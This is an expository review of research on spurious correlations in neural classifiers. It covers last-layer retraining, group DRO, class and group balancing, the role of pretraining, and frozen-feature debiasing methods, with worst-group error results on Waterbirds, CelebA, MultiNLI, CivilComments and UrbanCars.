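Subsampling can succeed with 224 bird photographs only because the network starts from useful features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained every layer of a network from scratch on about 500 group-balanced Waterbirds photographs and got a worst-group error of 64.4%. When they instead trained a network on the full, unbalanced training set and then retrained only its final layer on such a balanced set, the error was 6.9%.

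All the layers of a network except the last turn an image into a list of numbers called its representation, which has 2,048 entries in a ResNet-50. The last layer is a linear classifier applied to these numbers. If a network labels birds by their background, its representation may contain no usable information about the bird, or it may represent the bird well but give the background too much weight in the last layer. The worst-group error alone doesn't show which is the case.

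### Birds without their backgrounds

One way to distinguish them is to remove the spurious feature at test time. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested it on ordinary photographs and on the same birds against plain grey. The worst-group errors, converted from accuracies, were:

| Training photographs | Ordinary test photographs | Birds on grey |
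|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| Background matches in 95% | 26.2% | 6.3% |
| Background matches in 100% | 61.6% | 6.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 24.8% | 4.5% |

Even the network trained without any minority examples recognized the birds almost as well as the other networks did once the background was removed. On ordinary photographs, a network's output was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone, so a misleading background could outweigh a correctly recognized bird.

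The network in the last row was trained only on grey backgrounds, so it could not have learned the correlation from Waterbirds. Yet its error on ordinary photographs was nearly as high as that of the network trained at 95% correlation. Unfamiliar scenery may therefore cause some of the errors that people usually attribute to a learned correlation.

### Refitting the final layer

Kirichenko and colleagues used the following procedure, which they call deep feature reweighting and others call last-layer retraining:

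1. Train a network on the unbalanced training set in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Discard the final layer, freeze the others, and compute the representation of every example in a held-out set that has group labels.
3. Keep all the held-out examples in the smallest group and an equal number, chosen at random, from each other group.
4. Fit a new final layer to these examples by logistic regression, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty).
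5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times and average the weights.

They chose the strength of the penalty by worst-group accuracy, using half of the held-out set for fitting and half for the comparison. Besides the two image datasets, they used MultiNLI, in which negation words correlate with the label "contradiction" for a pair of sentences, and CivilComments, in which mentions of groups such as women or Muslims correlate with the label "toxic". The worst-group errors were:

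| Dataset | Ordinary training | After refitting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 25.1% | 7.1% | 8.6% |
| CelebA | 53.1% | 11.7% | 11.1% |
| MultiNLI | 34.1% | 25.3% | 22.3% |
| CivilComments | 44.4% | 29.9% | 30.1% |

Refitting thus came close to group DRO, which needs a group label for every training example. The average error rose from 1.9% to 5.8% on Waterbirds and from 4.7% to 8.7% on CelebA. Other methods that stop using a predictive spurious feature increase average error by a similar amount.

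The refit did not change the representation, so the whole improvement came from the final layer. On the two image datasets, most of the failure therefore came from how the network weighted its features. The evidence is weaker for the text datasets, where at least a quarter of the worst group was still misclassified.

### Comparison with the two-phase algorithm

Last-layer retraining, like the two-phase algorithm of Wald and colleagues, learns features from biased data and then learns how to combine them from held-out examples. Held-out data matter in both methods because a network can memorize its training examples, so their representations may differ from those of new examples.

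Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by refitting the layer on a balanced subset of the original training set. Worst-group error rose from 7.1% to 9.8% on Waterbirds and from 11.7% to 19.3% on CelebA. They then removed the minority groups from the first phase and used them only for the refit, which reduced the error from 68.1% to 10.1% on Waterbirds and from 78.3% to 11.0% on CelebA. On CelebA, refitting therefore worked better when the first phase had excluded the blond men than when the network had already fitted them.

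The two-phase algorithm chooses only two numbers in its second phase, while refitting the last layer of a ResNet-50 for two classes means choosing about 2,048 weights using about 500 Waterbirds examples. The new layer could normally interpolate these examples, so the proof for the two-phase algorithm does not rule out memorization here.

The L1 penalty reduces this risk by setting many weights to zero. Without it, the errors were 12.3% on Waterbirds and 14.0% on CelebA, still far below those of ordinary training. Balancing the groups therefore seems to provide most of the benefit. Linear theory helps explain why. In the hundred-point example, the classifier trained on a balanced subsample gave the spurious coordinate no weight, even though it fitted every retained point.

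The two-phase algorithm needs environment labels, whereas last-layer retraining needs held-out examples in which the correlation does not hold, and someone must identify those examples.

### What robust training changes

In *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) found that group DRO's advantage over ordinary training mostly disappeared when the final layer was refitted, which suggests that group DRO had not taught the networks much better core features. On Waterbirds, worst-group error was 31.2% with ordinary training and 9.4% with group DRO before refitting, and 8.9% and 10.0% after. Across their six image and text datasets, no robust training method improved on ordinary training by more than 1 to 2 percentage points once both had a refitted final layer.

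Networks trained with reweighting or group DRO often did worse on the worst group late in training than when stopped early, but refitting removed most of this difference too. The linear theorems predict that reweighting loses its effect as a classifier approaches its limit. These experiments suggest that in a deep network this happens mainly in the final layer, while the representation keeps its information about the core feature.

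Regularization showed a similar pattern on CelebA. Of the settings that Izmailov and colleagues tried, training without weight decay (the usual L2 penalty on a network's weights) gave the highest worst-group error before refitting and the lowest after it. This suggests that weight decay can improve the original classifier without improving its features.

### How much comes from pretraining

Most of these networks had trained on ImageNet before they saw the biased dataset, so their core features may predate it. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three ways of obtaining the representation. The table gives the worst-group error after refitting, with the error of the original network in brackets where there was one:

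| Representation | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, then trained on the dataset | 7.1% (25.1%) | 11.7% (53.1%) |
| Trained on the dataset from random weights | 46.1% (93.1%) | 15.0% (60.2%) |
| Pretrained only | 11.3% | 26.9% |

On Waterbirds, most of the useful features came from ImageNet, so the result is weak evidence about whether training on biased photographs teaches a network to recognize birds. CelebA provides better evidence, because a network trained from random weights on only the biased dataset still represented hair color well enough for an error of 15.0%. CelebA also has more than 30 times as many training photographs as Waterbirds.

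Stronger pretraining makes the Waterbirds result even less informative. Izmailov and colleagues refitted a ConvNext, a more recent image network, pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet. Its worst-group error was 6.0% without training on Waterbirds and 5.7% with it. They note that many of the bird species in Waterbirds are also classes in this version of ImageNet, and they advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning.

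In a comparison of 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, those with higher average accuracy also tended to have higher worst-group accuracy after refitting. The relation was less clear before refitting. The more accurate networks may therefore have better core features that their final layers do not use until they are refitted.

### Class balance and group balance

Last-layer retraining would be more useful if it worked without group labels. Earlier experiments had suggested that it could help even when the held-out set was as unbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

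They first suspected neural collapse, in which the representations of all training examples in a class converge to their mean. Majority examples would dominate that mean, and refitting a layer on held-out examples, which do not collapse, might lead to a better max-margin classifier. The measurements did not support this. Collapse did not appear within the usual training time, the refitted layer approached the max-margin classifier very slowly, and its smallest margin did not correlate well with group accuracy.

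Group balance explained the results much better. Refitting did not improve on ordinary training when the held-out set had the same group proportions as the training set, but it helped greatly when the held-out set was more balanced. Methods that use no group labels can produce some of this balance indirectly. One of them weights each held-out example by exp(−γp), where p is the original network's probability for the correct label. At γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Minority examples tend to have lower probabilities, so they tend to get more weight.

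Balancing the classes can also change the balance of groups, for better or worse. LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, compared several ways of balancing classes when training whole networks. One way is to discard examples from the larger class until the classes are equal. On CelebA, this removes only photographs of people without blond hair, so it keeps all 1,387 blond men and raises their share from about 0.9% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds, it removes about 70% of the landbirds and keeps only about 56 of the 184 landbirds on water. As a result, discarding examples lowered the worst-group error on CelebA and raised it on Waterbirds.

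Sampling the smaller class more often balances the classes without discarding data, but the benefit did not last on CelebA and CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy collapsed during long training to a level no better than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues attribute this to overfitting on the rarest examples, which the network sees repeatedly.

### Fine-tuned networks that interpolate

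LaBonte and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters, using ConvNeXt-V2 for images and BERT for text. They trained without early stopping and recorded which networks reached 100% training accuracy.

With suitable class balancing, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA kept rising with model size well after models were large enough to interpolate. On CivilComments, it fell slightly beyond that point. No BERT model interpolated MultiNLI, where the largest models did much better than the smallest. Increasing model size improved worst-group accuracy by up to 12 percentage points among interpolating models and up to 40 among those that did not interpolate.

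This comes close to the experiment missing from the dispute over model size, though LaBonte and colleagues balanced classes instead of groups. It shows that a pretrained network can keep improving on minority examples while fitting its training set perfectly. It does not isolate the effect of interpolation, because a larger pretrained network also starts with different features. The linear theorems assume fixed features, whereas fine-tuning changes them.

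### Frozen features from large pretrained models

Developers often use a large pretrained model without fine-tuning it at all. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) tested this approach with CLIP on UrbanCars, a set of images of two types of car. Both the background and an accompanying object correlate with the type of car. They kept CLIP frozen and trained only what came after it. The worst-group errors were:

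| Method | Worst-group error |
|---|---|
| Linear classifier on CLIP's features | 61.3% |
| PRISM, with spurious features proposed by a language model | 96.8% |
| PRISM, with the true spurious features named | 82.3% |
| Learned linear map, then a linear classifier | 18.8% |

PRISM, an earlier method, uses text descriptions of a spurious feature to find and remove a corresponding direction in CLIP's representation. It did worse than no correction, even when the researchers named the right features. Mertia and colleagues suggest that the background and object directions overlap, so removing one leaves part of the other, and that the removal can also damage information about the car.

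Their own method starts with pairs of training images that belong to different classes but have very similar representations. In 94.8% of the selected pairs, the two images shared a background or an object type, compared with 18.1% of all pairs from different classes. The method then learns a linear map that pushes the selected pairs apart while keeping images of the same class together, without labels for the spurious features.

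A linear map followed by a linear classifier is itself a linear classifier of the original features, apart from any rescaling in between. CLIP's frozen representation therefore already contained enough information for a linear classifier with an error of about 19%, but ordinary training of the final layer failed to find it. The scores suggest that the worst group had only about 62 test images, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the differences are much too large for sampling error to explain.

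Interpolation is probably not the cause of this failure. CLIP was not pretrained on the UrbanCars labels, so only the final layer could interpolate them. The number of pairs implies about 8,000 training images, but CLIP's standard models have at most 1,024 features. A linear classifier with so few features cannot fit arbitrary labels for that many images, so it would interpolate only if CLIP's features happened to separate the two types of car. The proportions of the pairs also imply that each spurious feature agreed with the label in about 95% of the images, and that both disagreed with it in only about 20 images. A classifier can lower its average loss by using two such features whether or not it interpolates.

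When the features do separate the classes, their scale matters. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, rewrote the squared norm that the max-margin classifier minimizes as

Σ v_k²/λ_k,

where λ_k is the variance of the representation along its k-th principal direction and v_k is the classifier's weight after rescaling that direction to variance 1. A direction with 25 times the variance is therefore 25 times cheaper to use. Whitening rescales all the directions to equal variance before training and removes this advantage, without group labels.

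In a simulation by Holstege and colleagues, the spurious feature was five times as large as the core one but agreed with the label on only 90% of examples. Their theorem for high dimensions implies that, after whitening, the core feature contributes about 0.97 to the output on a typical example and the spurious feature about 0.02. They also report better worst-group accuracy on standard benchmarks.

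Whitening helps less when the core feature is less reliable than the spurious one. It favors classifiers whose weighted sums are equal across the training points. The max-margin classifier in the hundred-point example already has this property, so whitening would hardly change it or its 100% error on new minority points.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Samples Speak*, also froze the representation, but they first trained the network on the biased dataset. If an example lies closer to another class's mean than to its own, their method treats it as a likely minority example. It then rescales each feature to reduce the difference between these examples and the rest, and trains a new classifier. Worst-group accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on average across image, text and medical datasets. The grouping step assumes that the spurious feature is strong enough to move minority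 examples toward the wrong class.

### Core features that refitting cannot recover

Last-layer retraining fails if the representation does not contain the core feature. The clearest case is the network that Kirichenko and colleagues trained on Waterbirds from random weights. Retraining its last layer reduced worst-group error from 93.1% to 46.1%, barely better than the 50% expected from random guessing between two classes.

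Li and colleagues, in their work on generative classifiers, also trained networks on Waterbirds from scratch and found no benefit from last-layer retraining that balanced only the classes. This result is harder to interpret because the features may have been poor, and because balancing only the classes leaves most of the correlation between bird and background in place.

Artificial images let researchers vary the difficulty of the core feature. Kirichenko and colleagues placed an easy handwritten digit above a harder image and made the harder image determine the label. When the digit agreed with the label on 95% or 99% of the training examples, they could recover the core feature from the representation almost as well as from a network trained without the digit. At 100% agreement, the original networks got every example in the worst group wrong, and how well refitting worked depended on the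 harder image.

They compared these results with a network that had trained on the digits alone and so had never seen the harder images. A new final layer on this network's features reached the following accuracies:

| Harder image | Accuracy with features learned from digits alone |
|---|---|
| Another handwritten digit | 92.5% |
| Coat or dress | 92.1% |
| Car or truck | 61.4% |

For cars and trucks, the network trained on the combined images did no better than this, so it learned almost nothing about the core feature from training. It did no better for coats and dresses either, although the accuracy there was high. A linear classifier can therefore recover a feature that the network never learned to represent when the task is easy. The combined images clearly helped only for the second digit, where they raised the accuracy to 99%.

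Refitting the final layer can recover a feature only partly. Image networks often classify by texture when texture and shape conflict. Retraining only the final layer of an ImageNet network on images with altered textures raised the share of decisions based on shape from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

Theoretical work suggests why a trained network can lack a core feature. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (2023) analyses a two-layer convolutional network that learns the spurious feature rapidly while its weights on the core feature barely change. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) finds a similar difference in speed early in training when the spurious feature is both common and stronger than the core one. Once the spurious feature fits most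 examples, their loss is small, so they contribute little to learning other features. A pretrained network may represent the core feature before this happens, which would explain why refitting works so much better on Waterbirds after pretraining.
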